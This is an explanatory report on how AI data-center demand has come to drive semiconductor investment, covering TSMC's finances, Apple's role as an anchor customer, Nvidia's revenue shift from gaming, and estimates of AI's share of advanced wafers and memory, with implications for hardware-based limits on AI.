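# How AI demand came to drive semiconductor roadmaps, and what this means for limits on AI computing

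## How chip generations are paid for, and who paid before AI

Each generation of computer chips relies on a new manufacturing process, which fits more transistors onto the same area of silicon or lets them run on less power. A chipmaker must spend billions of dollars on research, buildings and machines before the first chip goes on sale. For decades, buyers of personal computers and then of smartphones supplied most of that money, and artificial intelligence researchers used chips whose development those buyers had paid for. In the 2020s, companies that build data centers for AI have come to account for much of the growth in spending on advanced chips, and makers of phones, PCs and ordinary servers now depend partly on the money that AI brings in.

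The change matters outside the industry because several ways to slow or control AI operate through hardware. Compute-based restraint is any deliberate limit on AI imposed through the manufacture, sale or use of computing equipment. How much such a limit would burden everyone else depends on how far general computing (phones, PCs, ordinary servers, game hardware and scientific machines) has come to rely on AI spending.

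### What chipmakers build and how they count it

Most companies that sell advanced chips don't own a chip factory. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The largest foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), opened in 1987 and has never sold chips under its own name. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC reported making 12,682 different products for 534 customers. It had 69.9% of world foundry sales that year, while Samsung, in second place, had 7.2%, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce published in Focus Taiwan. The companies that pay for advanced chips are therefore largely TSMC's customers.

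A process node is one generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC's recent nodes have names such as N5, N3, N2 and A14. Node names once tracked the size of features on the chip, but they stopped doing so below about 14 to 16 nanometers, where new transistor designs and marketing decisions took over from simple shrinking, according to the OECD's *The chip landscape*. Performance is a better way to compare nodes. TSMC said in July 2026 that A14, due in volume production in 2028, would run 10 to 15% faster than N2 at the same power, or use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*). The leading edge is the newest one or two nodes in volume production, which in mid-2026 were N2 and N3.

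Chip factories, or fabs, process wafers, thin discs of silicon that are later cut into dozens or hundreds of chips. The industry measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter production each month. The OECD points out that this figure doesn't account for chip size or for yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Two fabs with equal capacity can therefore produce very different numbers of usable chips.

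Processors rely on DRAM, the working memory of phones, PCs and servers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked DRAM that sits next to a processor and feeds it data much faster than ordinary DRAM does. Memory and advanced processors are mostly made in separate fabs, so spare capacity at a processor fab usually can't relieve a memory shortage. In the OECD data, 96% of the fabs that can make advanced logic chips (the chips that compute) make nothing else, and more than 88% of commodity memory fabs make only memory.

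Advanced packaging joins several pieces of silicon into one component. TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) places processor dies and HBM side by side in a single package. Nearly every large AI accelerator (a data-center chip for training or running AI models) needs this kind of packaging.

TSMC's capital expenditure, which is its spending on fabs, tools and other long-lived equipment, was about $41 billion in 2025. In July 2026 the company raised its 2026 budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, with 70 to 80% assigned to advanced process technologies and 10 to 20% to packaging, testing and related work.

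### Why a new node needs a large early buyer

A fab's costs are mostly fixed, meaning the owner pays them whether or not the machines are busy. The largest is depreciation, a yearly charge that spreads the price of equipment over its working life. In 2025, depreciation at TSMC was NT$638 billion (New Taiwan dollars, about 31 to the US dollar), or about 42% of its NT$1,528 billion cost of revenue. Pay and benefits made up another 15%, and a foundry cannot easily let go of engineers it will need again in a year. In addition to its cost of revenue, TSMC spent NT$246 billion on research and development.

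Volume matters because a fab spreads its fixed costs across the wafers it makes. Suppose a fab has fixed costs of $3 billion a year and capacity for 300,000 wafers a year. If it runs full, each wafer must recover $10,000 of those costs. If a third of the orders fail to appear, each remaining wafer must recover $15,000. Someone has to absorb the extra $5,000 per wafer, even though the remaining customers get nothing more for it. Rising equipment prices have made unused capacity more expensive. The OECD found that the average advanced logic fab had a capacity of 72,000 wafers a month (in 8-inch equivalents), against 47,000 for fabs making older kinds of logic, and attributed the growth in size to the search for economies of scale.

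The buyer also has to come early. Yields are low when a node is new, and engineers raise them by running wafers, finding defects and adjusting the process. The first large customer therefore pays for much of the learning that later customers benefit from. Even TSMC, a very profitable foundry, expected the start-up of N2 to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026, a period of very strong demand.

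Dependability matters because a foundry has to commit money long before it can know what the market will look like. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts in July 2026 that developing a node such as A14, building the capacity and ramping up production now takes five to seven years. Customers' forecasts are an imperfect guide. Wei said he believed each customer individually, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", since every chief executive plans to win. At the end of 2025 TSMC held about NT$190 billion that customers had paid to reserve capacity. That equals roughly 15% of what it spent on plant and equipment that year, so TSMC carries most of the risk itself.

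These facts favor customers with huge orders, high-priced products, and schedules the foundry can plan around. Once such a customer has covered the fixed costs and the early learning, smaller buyers can afford to use a node that they could never have justified funding alone.

### Personal computers, and the fields that borrowed from them

In the PC era, the PC market as a whole served as the anchor customer. Buyers used general-purpose processors for office work, games, engineering and much else, and each purchase helped pay for the next design. *Arch2030* (2016), a paper on the future of computer architecture research, credits this large combined market with spreading the substantial cost of the designs. Intel, the leading maker of PC processors, filled its own fabs with its own products. Foundries also relied on PC demand, making graphics chips and other parts. Nvidia then sold mainly to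 gamers, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said it was TSMC's largest customer "during the PC revolution" (quoted in PCGamesN's *Nvidia beats Apple to become chipmaker TSMC's biggest customer*).

Fields with unusual needs had little chance of paying for their own chips. According to *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), an essay on how available hardware steers research, a specialized chip might beat a general-purpose one at release, but the next general-purpose generation could soon erase its lead. The few attempts to build specialized research supercomputers were short-lived and financially unsustainable. A next-generation chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop. By 2022, scientific computing was in a weak position. According to *Reinventing High Performance Computing*, published that year, the traditional computing vendors had become small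 economic players, and many relied on government money for the engineering behind their most advanced machines.

Deep learning, the approach behind current AI, also relied at first on chips developed for other markets. Many of its main ideas date from the 1960s to the 1990s, according to *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019), but researchers had to wait for enough cheap computation to make them work. They found much of it in graphics cards, which programmers had learned to use for calculations unrelated to graphics. AI laboratories were a small group of buyers for these cards, and the gaming market had already justified the cost of designing and manufacturing them.

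Building chips only for AI later became sensible for two reasons. First, general-purpose processors began improving more slowly. According to *The Deep Learning Revolution*, their performance doubled every year and a half between 1985 and 2003, but by the late 2010s it was expected to take 20 years to double. Waiting for the next general-purpose chip was no longer a good substitute for building a specialized one. Second, the AI market grew large enough to repay the design costs, a condition that *Arch2030* said only a few specialized chips could meet.

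### Apple at TSMC

The smartphone came between the PC and AI, and its market produced the clearest example of an anchor customer, Apple. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reconstructs how the arrangement began. Apple designed its own phone processors but depended on Samsung, a rival in phones, to make them. Intel turned the business down because its chief executive, Paul Otellini, doubted that the volume would justify the low margin. Apple's Jeff Williams then asked Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, for so much capacity at the 20-nanometer node that Apple suggested TSMC cut its dividend to pay for it. TSMC borrowed instead and in 2013 committed $10 billion to fabs that Apple had promised to fill.

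The first of these processors, the A8, shipped in 2014. SemiAnalysis estimates that Apple's annual spending at TSMC rose from about $2 billion that year to $24 billion in 2025. Apple also took more than half of the output at each TSMC node launch from 20 nanometers until N2, and at some launches nearly all of it. The iPhone suited the economics of a new node well because Apple sold around 200 million a year, released a new model every autumn, and told TSMC its orders about three years ahead. In 2016 Apple also funded the development of InFO, a packaging method for thinner phones, which helped create the suppliers and skills now used to make AI accelerators.

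TSMC does not name its large customers, but its 2025 accounts list NT$645 billion from a "Customer B", almost certainly Apple. That is about $20.7 billion, well below the $24 billion in the SemiAnalysis model. Apple may also not explain all of the growth in TSMC's capital expenditure. Kundojjala and colleagues attribute to Apple the difference between an average of $2.4 billion a year in 2005–2009 and a total of $98 billion over 2019–2022. By their own figures, though, spending had already reached $5.9 billion in 2010, four years before Apple's A8, and the later period included the surge in electronics demand during the pandemic. Apple was not always a reliable customer either. In 2015 it gave Samsung more than 60% of the orders for its next processor, after TSMC had built capacity for it.

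Still, a company that buys most of a node's first wafers year after year pays for the period when yields are worst, and no other customer in the 2010s could do that on the same scale. Makers of cheaper phones, PC processors, graphics cards and small numbers of AI chips could then adopt a process that already worked.

### Three claims about AI's new role

The reversal of dependence is the shift from AI using chips funded by other markets to those markets using chips funded by AI. People who describe it often conflate three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that AI buyers supply most of the growth in chipmakers' revenue, that they pay for the factories, and that they determine which technical features chipmakers develop.

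The claim about growth depends on the difference between average and marginal share. AI's average share is its part of all revenue or capacity, while its marginal share is its part of the increase. The two can differ widely. TSMC's largest customer in 2025, which Asia Business Daily's *Driven by Surging Demand for AI GPUs* identifies as Nvidia, brought in 19% of revenue but about 41% of the growth over 2024. Apple, which spent slightly more than it had the year before, brought in 17% of revenue but only 2% of the growth.

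It is harder to tell whether AI pays for the factories, because a foundry pools the money from all its customers. TSMC generated NT$2,275 billion in cash from its operations in 2025 and spent NT$1,272 billion on plant and equipment. Phone makers, carmakers and PC companies all contributed to that cash, and nobody can trace a particular fab to a particular customer's payments. AI's influence on the decision to build is clearer. When asked in July 2026 what kind of demand was behind the latest increase in capital expenditure, Wei said it was all related to AI, although later in the call he also mentioned rising tool prices. AI orders can therefore be the reason a factory is built even when other customers supplied much of the cash.

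The technical features of TSMC's new nodes favor AI chips in some cases but not in others. A16, which follows N2, delivers power through the back of the chip, a design that suits large, hot data-center processors. Kundojjala and colleagues expect phone makers to skip it. TSMC developed A14 for both phones and high-performance computing, and offers back-side power only in a separate version. SemiAnalysis forecasts that Apple will take 67% of A14, up from 48% of N2 and A16 combined. Strong AI orders could change that, but if the forecast holds, a phone company will again buy most of a new node even as AI supplies the growth. At the start of 2026, Nvidia still bought mainly from nodes one or two steps behind the newest, so its rising payments to TSMC did not mean that it was paying for the first, expensive wafers.

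TSMC reports sales for high-performance computing (HPC) as a single platform, which by its own description covers PCs, tablets, game consoles and ordinary servers as well as AI chips. Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* notes that it also includes processors for Apple's Mac computers. Many accounts nonetheless treat the platform as a stand-in for AI. A process built for HPC customers may serve AI first and still be useful to others.

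### Why the reversal matters for limits on AI

If a government had banned AI laboratories from buying advanced chips in 2014, the ban would barely have reduced the funding for the next node. Apple would still have ordered the A8, TSMC would still have built its 20-nanometer fabs, and gamers would still have paid for the next graphics card. A poorly designed rule could have done damage by restricting graphics cards themselves, since gamers and AI researchers used the same products.

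The same measure today would remove the demand behind most of TSMC's current expansion, which would both hurt and help general computing. Other users would lose the funding effect, which is the benefit they get from process, packaging and factory investment that AI revenue pays for. They would also escape the crowding-out effect, which is the harm they suffer when AI buyers take scarce wafers or memory and drive up the price. Both effects are already occurring. On its July 2026 call, TSMC raised its capital budget and said that rising component prices were hurting consumer and other price-sensitive markets.

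The two effects would probably arrive at different times. Wafers and memory that AI buyers gave up could reach other customers within months, at least where the same production lines can serve both. If TSMC delayed or canceled a node for lack of AI orders, customers wouldn't feel the loss until the node was due, which on Wei's schedule could be five years away or more.

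## Nvidia's change from a gaming company to a data-center company

Nvidia sells processors to both gamers and AI buyers, and until early 2026 it published separate sales figures for the two groups. Its accounts therefore show how one company went from depending on gamers to depending on AI buyers. They are most relevant to the claims that AI is responsible for the growth in chip revenue and that it determines which features chipmakers develop.

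### Sales since 2020

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 ran from about February 2025 to January 2026. The annual figures below for fiscal 2024 to 2026 come from Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts, and those for earlier years from its previous annual reports. The shares don't add up to 100% because Nvidia also sells workstation cards, car computers and other products.

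| Period | Gaming revenue ($ billion) | Data-center revenue ($ billion) | Gaming share | Data-center share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter to July 2020 | 1.65 | 1.75 | 43% | 45% |
| Fiscal 2021 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 47% | 40% |
| Fiscal 2022 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 46% | 39% |
| Fiscal 2023 | 9.1 | 15.0 | 34% | 56% |
| Fiscal 2024 | 10.4 | 47.5 | 17% | 78% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 11.4 | 115.2 | 9% | 88% |
| Fiscal 2026 | 16.0 | 193.7 | 7% | 90% |
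| Quarter to October 2026 | under 8.2 | 107.6 | under 7% | 93% |

Nvidia's data-center sales first passed its gaming sales in the quarter to July 2020, just after it bought Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. Mellanox brought in about 14% of the company's revenue that quarter, or roughly $540 million, and without it gaming would have stayed well ahead. Gaming retook the lead in the next quarter and still held it in the quarter to January 2022, with $3.42 billion against $3.26 billion, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Earnings Hit Record $7.64B On Monster Gains*.

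Data-center revenue moved ahead of gaming revenue for good in the following quarter, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nvidia reported that gaming revenue then fell to $1.83 billion in the quarter to January 2023, 46% less than a year earlier, after pandemic buying faded and cryptocurrency miners stopped needing graphics cards. The crossover was therefore partly due to a bad year for gaming, but the huge gap that opened afterward came from AI.

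In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, put the increase from a year earlier at $58.8 billion, of which data centers supplied about $56.4 billion, or 96%.

Nvidia's revenue from networking equipment, such as the cables and switches that connect accelerators, passed its gaming revenue in fiscal 2025. In fiscal 2026, networking revenue was $31.4 billion, almost twice gaming revenue. Two direct customers accounted for 22% and 14% of Nvidia's total revenue that year, so each spent far more with Nvidia than the entire gaming market did. These customers may be server assemblers that buy on behalf of several cloud companies.

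### How game cards became research machines

A graphics processor, or GPU, contains many small arithmetic units that perform the same calculation on different pixels at the same time. Early GPUs offered only a fixed set of visual effects. Game developers wanted to design their own lighting and surfaces, so in 2001 Nvidia began selling chips that could run their short programs. Gamers paid for this flexibility because it made games look better.

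Programmable graphics chips could do other kinds of arithmetic too, but scientists had to express their problems as drawing tasks, storing their numbers as an image and reading the answer off the pixels. CUDA, which Nvidia introduced in late 2006, removed this requirement by combining changes to the chip with a programming language close to ordinary C. A researcher could write a calculation, divide it into thousands of parallel pieces and send them directly to the arithmetic units.

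Nvidia put CUDA into its ordinary game cards instead of reserving it for an expensive professional line. Millions of gamers therefore helped pay for circuits and software that most of them never used, and any student with a recent Nvidia card owned a small parallel computer.

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto used two GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that drew much of the field to deep learning. Training took five to six days. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, an amount Nvidia had chosen to suit games, so the researchers had to split the network across the two.

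Nvidia gives a similar account in its annual report for fiscal 2026. It credits demand for 3D graphics and the scale of the gaming market with making possible its later platforms for science and AI. Sales figures support this account, since Nvidia's gaming business was still larger than its data-center business 15 years after CUDA appeared.

### Separate chips for data centers

Nvidia's first data-center cards mostly reused the silicon in its game cards. Once data-center customers would pay thousands of dollars for a single processor, Nvidia could afford to design chips just for them. The P100 accelerator of 2016 had its own die and used HBM. That year's game cards kept GDDR, a cheaper type of DRAM that sits on the circuit board around the processor.

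The V100 followed in 2017 with tensor cores, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers. This multiplication is most of the work in running a neural network. By 2020 TSMC was making Nvidia's A100 accelerator while Samsung made the chips for its RTX 30 game cards, although Nvidia used the architecture name Ampere for both. The A100 also left out the game cards' ray-tracing circuits, which calculate how light travels through a scene.

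Nvidia's gaming and data-center products also moved onto different release schedules. Nvidia now aims to release new data-center products every year. Its RTX 50 gaming cards arrived in January 2025, 27 months after the RTX 40 series, and used the same TSMC process as their predecessors.

AI customers can also influence chip designs before they are final, whereas the AlexNet researchers had no influence over the design of the GTX 580. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* reproduces a company statement that Nvidia is working with the AI developer Anthropic to optimize future architectures for Anthropic's workloads.

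### AI engineering in game cards

Tensor cores reached gamers in 2018 with the RTX 20 series, a year after they appeared in the V100. Games had little use for them at the time, so Nvidia created deep learning super sampling (DLSS) to put them to use. With DLSS, the card draws each frame at a lower resolution than the screen's, and a neural network fills in the missing detail. Drawing fewer pixels takes less time, so the card can display more frames per second. Later versions also generate entire frames between those the game draws.

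AI methods have since become central to how Nvidia sells game cards. Nvidia (2026) listed DLSS 4.5 among its gaming highlights for fiscal 2026. In the quarter to April 2026, it previewed DLSS 5, which it called its most significant graphics breakthrough since ray tracing in 2018. That is a marketing claim, but it shows that the company expects improvements in graphics to come from AI.

Generated frames make motion look smoother, but they don't make a game respond sooner to the player, so they benefit gamers less than the same number of ordinarily rendered frames would. In January 2025 Nvidia advertised the $549 RTX 5070 as matching the RTX 4090, which had cost $1,599 at launch, but the comparison depended on counting generated frames. Nvidia still develops some hardware mainly for graphics, including ray-tracing circuits, so game cards are more than cut-down AI products.

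In a similar change, researchers who once adapted gaming chips for scientific computing can now buy a version of an AI platform. Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest data-center platform, includes Rubin HPC, a GPU for simulation and data processing, according to the statement that TechPowerUp reproduces.

### Competition for wafers and memory

Game cards and accelerators both need processor wafers, and Nvidia's Blackwell generation used closely related TSMC processes for both. Their memory supplies are linked less directly, because game cards use GDDR instead of HBM, but the same few DRAM makers produce both. Game cards don't need CoWoS packaging, so a shortage of CoWoS capacity limits accelerators without directly reducing the supply of game cards.

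Nvidia's accounts show a strong incentive to favor data centers, though the company doesn't publish how it divides wafers or memory between its products. In fiscal 2026, the segment that contains most of its AI products kept 67 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit, while the Graphics segment kept 41 cents.

In February 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, warned that supply constraints would affect gaming "in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 and beyond", as quoted in TechRepublic's *The $120 Billion AI Machine*. TechSpot inferred, without an announcement from Nvidia, that the RTX 50 Super series, an expected mid-generation update, would not arrive soon and might never appear.

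The RTX 5090 had an official launch price of $1,999, but around the time of Nvidia's May results it was selling for more than $4,000, according to PCGamesN's *Nvidia is so dominated by AI, it no longer sees gaming GPUs*. The 5090 is an extreme case, since it is the top model and its 32 gigabytes of memory also appeal to people who run AI models at home. Retailers, card makers and memory suppliers may have collected much of the increase.

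Workstation cards may have taken some of the chips and memory that could have gone into gaming cards. The RTX PRO 6000 workstation card uses the same chip design as the RTX 5090 gaming card, with three times as much of the same kind of memory, and sells for several times the 5090's launch price. In the quarter to January 2026, gaming revenue fell 13% from the previous quarter, while revenue from professional visualization, which includes workstation cards, rose 74%. Each change was roughly half a billion dollars.

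This pattern fits the explanation that Nvidia moved scarce memory to its more profitable cards, but doesn't prove it. Nvidia attributed the fall in gaming to retailers' inventories returning to normal after the holidays. By the following quarter, demand had weakened too. Wccftech reported that high memory and system prices had slowed consumer PC demand while workstation sales remained strong.

Nvidia's choices explain only part of the pressure on gamers. Memory makers decide how much of their capacity goes to HBM and how much to other DRAM, such as the GDDR used in game cards. If they make too little GDDR, Nvidia can't supply enough game cards even if it wants to.

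### What gaming is still worth to Nvidia

Between fiscal 2021 and fiscal 2026, gaming's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 47% to 7%, even though gaming revenue doubled. Gaming brought in $16.0 billion in fiscal 2026, close to the whole company's revenue in fiscal 2021, which GfxSpeak's *Nvidia's Q4 FY22 results drive ahead* gives as $16.68 billion.

The starting year matters, however, because fiscal 2022 was a boom year, when people were spending more time at home and cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards. Gaming revenue rose 29% from then to fiscal 2026, but US inflation accounts for about two-thirds of that increase, so real growth was modest.

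Nvidia's gaming revenue has been harder to track since May 2026, when the company stopped reporting it separately. Nvidia now combines it with revenue from workstations, cars, robotics and other devices as Edge Computing. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) compared eight quarters for which both sets of figures exist and confirmed that the new category equals the four old non-data-center categories combined.

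Edge Computing revenue reached $8.2 billion in the quarter to October 2026, up 42% from a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Gaming may not have grown, though. When Nvidia recast its older results to use the Edge Computing category, the category's revenue rose slightly from the previous quarter in the quarter to January 2026, even though gaming revenue fell by 13%. The category also includes workstation cards bought for AI, so it overstates Nvidia's business outside AI.

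Gaming still earns a substantial profit. The Graphics segment, which includes game and workstation cards, earned $9.2 billion in operating income in fiscal 2026. Gaming could not support Nvidia at its present size, since the company spent $18.5 billion on research and development that year, more than its gaming revenue. But much of that research is on accelerators, networking and complete data-center systems, which gamers don't need. In fiscal 2021, Nvidia developed both its game cards and accelerators with a research budget of about $3.9 billion.

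A gaming business of today's size could therefore probably pay for its own chip designs, although perhaps with fewer features and longer gaps between generations. The accounts don't show how well it would do alone, because Nvidia divides the cost of its shared architecture between the two segments, and the Graphics segment would have to cover more of that cost without AI sales.

Gaming's share of Nvidia's orders to suppliers has fallen much further. Nvidia's supply commitments, its promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer. The new total is about 12 times Edge Computing's annual revenue at its latest quarterly rate, so most of those purchases must be for data centers.

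## Measuring AI's share of chip revenue, wafers and investment

AI's share of the chip industry depends heavily on which AI products are counted and what total they are compared with. In 2025, AI accelerators are estimated to have used about a tenth of the world's most advanced processor wafers and about nine-tenths of its HBM, and to have brought in just under a fifth of TSMC's revenue.

The revenue figures come mainly from TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, estimated how much manufacturing capacity the four largest accelerator designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025. SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) forecasts AI's share of TSMC's N3 node.

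| Total | Period | Share | Products counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC revenue | 2025 | 58% | Whole HPC platform |
| TSMC revenue | Third quarter of 2026 | 68% | Whole HPC platform |
| TSMC revenue | 2025 | "High-teens percent" | AI accelerators |
| World HBM sales | 2025 | About 90% | Four designers' accelerators |
| CoWoS capacity | 2025 | 87% to just over 90% | Four designers' accelerators |
| World 3 to 5 nm processor wafers | 2025 | 10 to 12% | Four designers' accelerators |
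| TSMC N3 wafers | 2026 (forecast) | Just under 60% | Accelerators, host CPUs and networking chips |
| TSMC N3 wafers | 2027 (forecast) | 86% | AI demand |

### The HPC platform and AI accelerators

TSMC's HPC platform brought in about $71 billion of the company's $122 billion revenue in 2025, including roughly $22 billion from accelerators. The other $49 billion or so came from the rest of the platform, which includes networking chips and, according to Culpium's *TSMC Earnings Show AI Is Lifting All Boats*, Bitcoin-mining chips. HPC overtook smartphones as TSMC's largest source of revenue in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in the last weeks of that year, so HPC's lead did not begin with the generative AI boom.

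*台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language report on TSMC's October call, gives HPC a 68% share of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and smartphones 21%. The HPC share was 13 percentage points higher than in the last quarter of 2025. HPC revenue rose by about $13 billion over that period, and TSMC's total revenue rose by roughly the same amount. Phone revenue fell, though seasonal orders may explain some of that.

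TSMC announced its current definition of an AI accelerator on its fourth-quarter earnings call in January 2025. It covers AI GPUs, AI ASICs (chips designed for one kind of work, such as Google's TPUs) and HBM controllers (the circuits that manage a stack of memory), as long as customers use them to train or run AI in data centers. Nenni (2025), in *TSMC Reports Fourth Quarter EPS of NT$14.45 (+38.8%)!!!!*, reproduces a transcript of the call, which has "AI6" in place of "AI ASICs", evidently a mishearing.

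This definition leaves out much of what an AI data center contains. Wei said in October 2026 that it excludes server CPUs, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026), even though TSMC says AI agents are increasing demand for them. The definition also doesn't mention the switch chips that connect accelerators. When an analyst asked about networking and other non-AI products in January 2026, Wei replied that they were related to AI. The accelerator figure is therefore a minimum for AI's share of TSMC's revenue, and the HPC figure is a rough maximum for data-center AI.

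Nvidia's payments to TSMC give some idea of how much the definition omits. Nvidia appears to have accounted for 19% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, about as much as accelerators from all designers combined. If both figures are right, a good part of Nvidia's payments went toward products other than accelerators, such as game chips, CPUs and network switches.

### How Epoch AI estimates the use of components

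No company publishes the number of wafers that go into accelerators, so Epoch AI works it out from sales figures and technical specifications. The calculation in its *Methodology* compares the total supply of each component with the amount that accelerators needed.

Epoch first estimates the supply of wafers. TSMC reports the share of its wafer revenue that comes from each node, and Epoch divides each node's revenue by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, N3 brought in about $8.0 billion, or about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. Epoch assumes that TSMC has about 90% of world capacity at these nodes, which gives a world total of about 445,000 wafers.

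TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch takes analysts' estimates for the end of each year and assumes steady growth between them. Those estimates are 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch measures HBM in dollars, relying mainly on figures from Micron, one of the three main producers. Micron valued the market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

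Epoch then estimates how many accelerators each designer made. It starts from quarterly sales and shifts them back in time, because a chip sold in June may contain a processor die that TSMC finished in April. It assumes a gap of ten weeks for processor wafers and eight weeks for HBM and CoWoS. Epoch also adds chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not sold, including 600,000 to 700,000 H20 accelerators that Nvidia could no longer ship to China after the US restricted exports in April 2025.

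The next step is to convert chip counts into materials. Suppose a wafer has room for 60 dies, each accelerator needs two, 70% of the dies work and 97% of packages survive assembly. One wafer provides about 20 finished accelerators, so a million need about 49,000 wafers. For HBM, Epoch multiplies the memory in each chip by a price per gigabyte and adds an allowance for memory lost in failed packages.

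Finally, Epoch divides the amount used by the supply. Many inputs are uncertain, including yields, prices and the contents of Nvidia's inventory. Epoch therefore gives each a range of plausible values and runs the calculation 10,000 times with different combinations, according to its *FAQ*. The annual results are more reliable than the quarterly ones, which depend heavily on the assumed delays.

Epoch's shorter analysis puts the four designers' share at about 12% of advanced processor wafers and over 90% of both CoWoS and HBM. Its longer methodology gives about 10% of processor wafers, 87% of CoWoS and 90% of HBM. Both imply that the designers used around 400,000 processor wafers, but the shorter analysis assumes a 16-week delay, so it compares that number with the smaller supply of an earlier period.

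Other analysts' estimates are close to Epoch's. SemiAnalysis's estimates of N3 shipments in 2025 are 4 to 13% lower, depending on the quarter. The research firm TrendForce estimates that Nvidia took 68% of HBM by value in 2025, compared with Epoch's 69%. All of these analysts use many of the same company disclosures and industry reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between independent estimates would be.

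### Why the shares differ so much between components

AI dominates demand for HBM and CoWoS because few other products need them. Phone makers have no use for a stack of memory that costs more than the phone's processor, but they do want the newest transistors. Epoch AI estimates that Apple probably used more N3 wafers in 2025 than all four accelerator designers together.

The four designers' share of HBM rose from about 66% in 2024 to about 90% in 2025, but AI's share probably rose much less. Epoch doesn't track Chinese designers such as Huawei, so their purchases are counted under "Other". Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before US export controls took effect in December 2024. "Other" reached 36% of world supply in that quarter, then fell to 15% in the first quarter of 2025. At least part of the four designers' gain therefore came from supply that had gone to Chinese AI companies.

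Accelerators also make up a much larger share of TSMC's revenue than of its wafers. Epoch's figures imply that the four designers used about 177,000 processor wafers in 2024, or about 1.4% of the 12.9 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers that TSMC shipped. TSMC said that accelerators brought in close to a mid-teens percentage of its revenue that year. Most of TSMC's wafers use older and much cheaper processes, and accelerator designers also pay for packaging.

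Epoch estimates that the four designers' accelerators used $7.0 billion of processor wafers and $8.3 billion of CoWoS packaging in 2025. The $15.3 billion total is about 12.5% of TSMC's revenue, well below the "high-teens" share TSMC reported. TSMC's category also includes HBM controllers and accelerators from other designers, such as Meta and Microsoft, and its prices may be higher than Epoch assumes. These differences could plausibly explain the gap of roughly $6 billion, but neither organization publishes enough detail to confirm this.

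### From a tenth of advanced wafers to most of N3

Much of the difference between Epoch's estimate of 10 to 12% and the SemiAnalysis forecast of nearly 60% a year later comes from accelerators moving to a newer node. AI's use of advanced wafers did not grow fivefold in that year. In 2025, Nvidia's Blackwell chips used a process in the N5 family. In 2026, Nvidia's Rubin, Google's latest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 use N3, which until then had mainly been used for phones and PCs.

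Epoch also combines N3 and N5 in one total, while Chiam and colleagues consider N3 alone, so comparing their figures requires a rough conversion. N3 brought in 30% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and N5 brought in 33%. In the third quarter, the shares were 33% and 28%. At Epoch's prices, N3 would have made up 44 to 51% of the wafers from the two nodes. If AI took 60% of N3 and none of N5, it would have used about 26 to 31% of the combined total. AI's real share must have been higher, because Nvidia was still using N5 for Blackwell, which Chiam and colleagues expected to outsell Rubin in 2026.

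On this basis, AI's share rose from about a tenth to more than a quarter. Some of that increase comes from a broader definition of AI. Chiam and colleagues include the CPUs that manage accelerators and the chips that link them into a network, which Epoch leaves out. They also count companies beyond the four Epoch covers, such as Meta.

The N3 figures are forecasts that Chiam and colleagues published in March 2026. The 86% figure for 2027 depends partly on phone makers moving to N2, as many had already planned to do, so AI could take nearly all of N3 while phone companies remained the main buyers of N2, the newer node. The shift is not entirely voluntary, because Chiam and colleagues expect some customers that stay on N3 to receive fewer wafers than they want.

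### A worked example of average and marginal share

TSMC's long-run forecasts can be used to compare AI's average share of revenue with its marginal share, meaning its share of revenue growth. In January 2026, TSMC forecast that from 2024 to 2029 its accelerator revenue would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year and its total revenue by about 25% a year. The calculation below assumes that accelerators made up 15% of TSMC's 2024 revenue of $90.1 billion and that accelerator revenue grows by 57% a year.

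| | 2024 ($ billion) | 2029 ($ billion) | Increase ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | 13.5 | 128.9 | 115.4 |
| Everything else | 76.6 | 146.0 | 69.4 |
| Total | 90.1 | 274.9 | 184.8 |
| Accelerators' share | 15% | 47% | 62% |

Accelerators would supply 62% of the growth over the five years but bring in less than half of revenue at the end. Revenue from everything else would nearly double, growing by about 14% a year, although that category includes server CPUs and networking chips for AI data centers.

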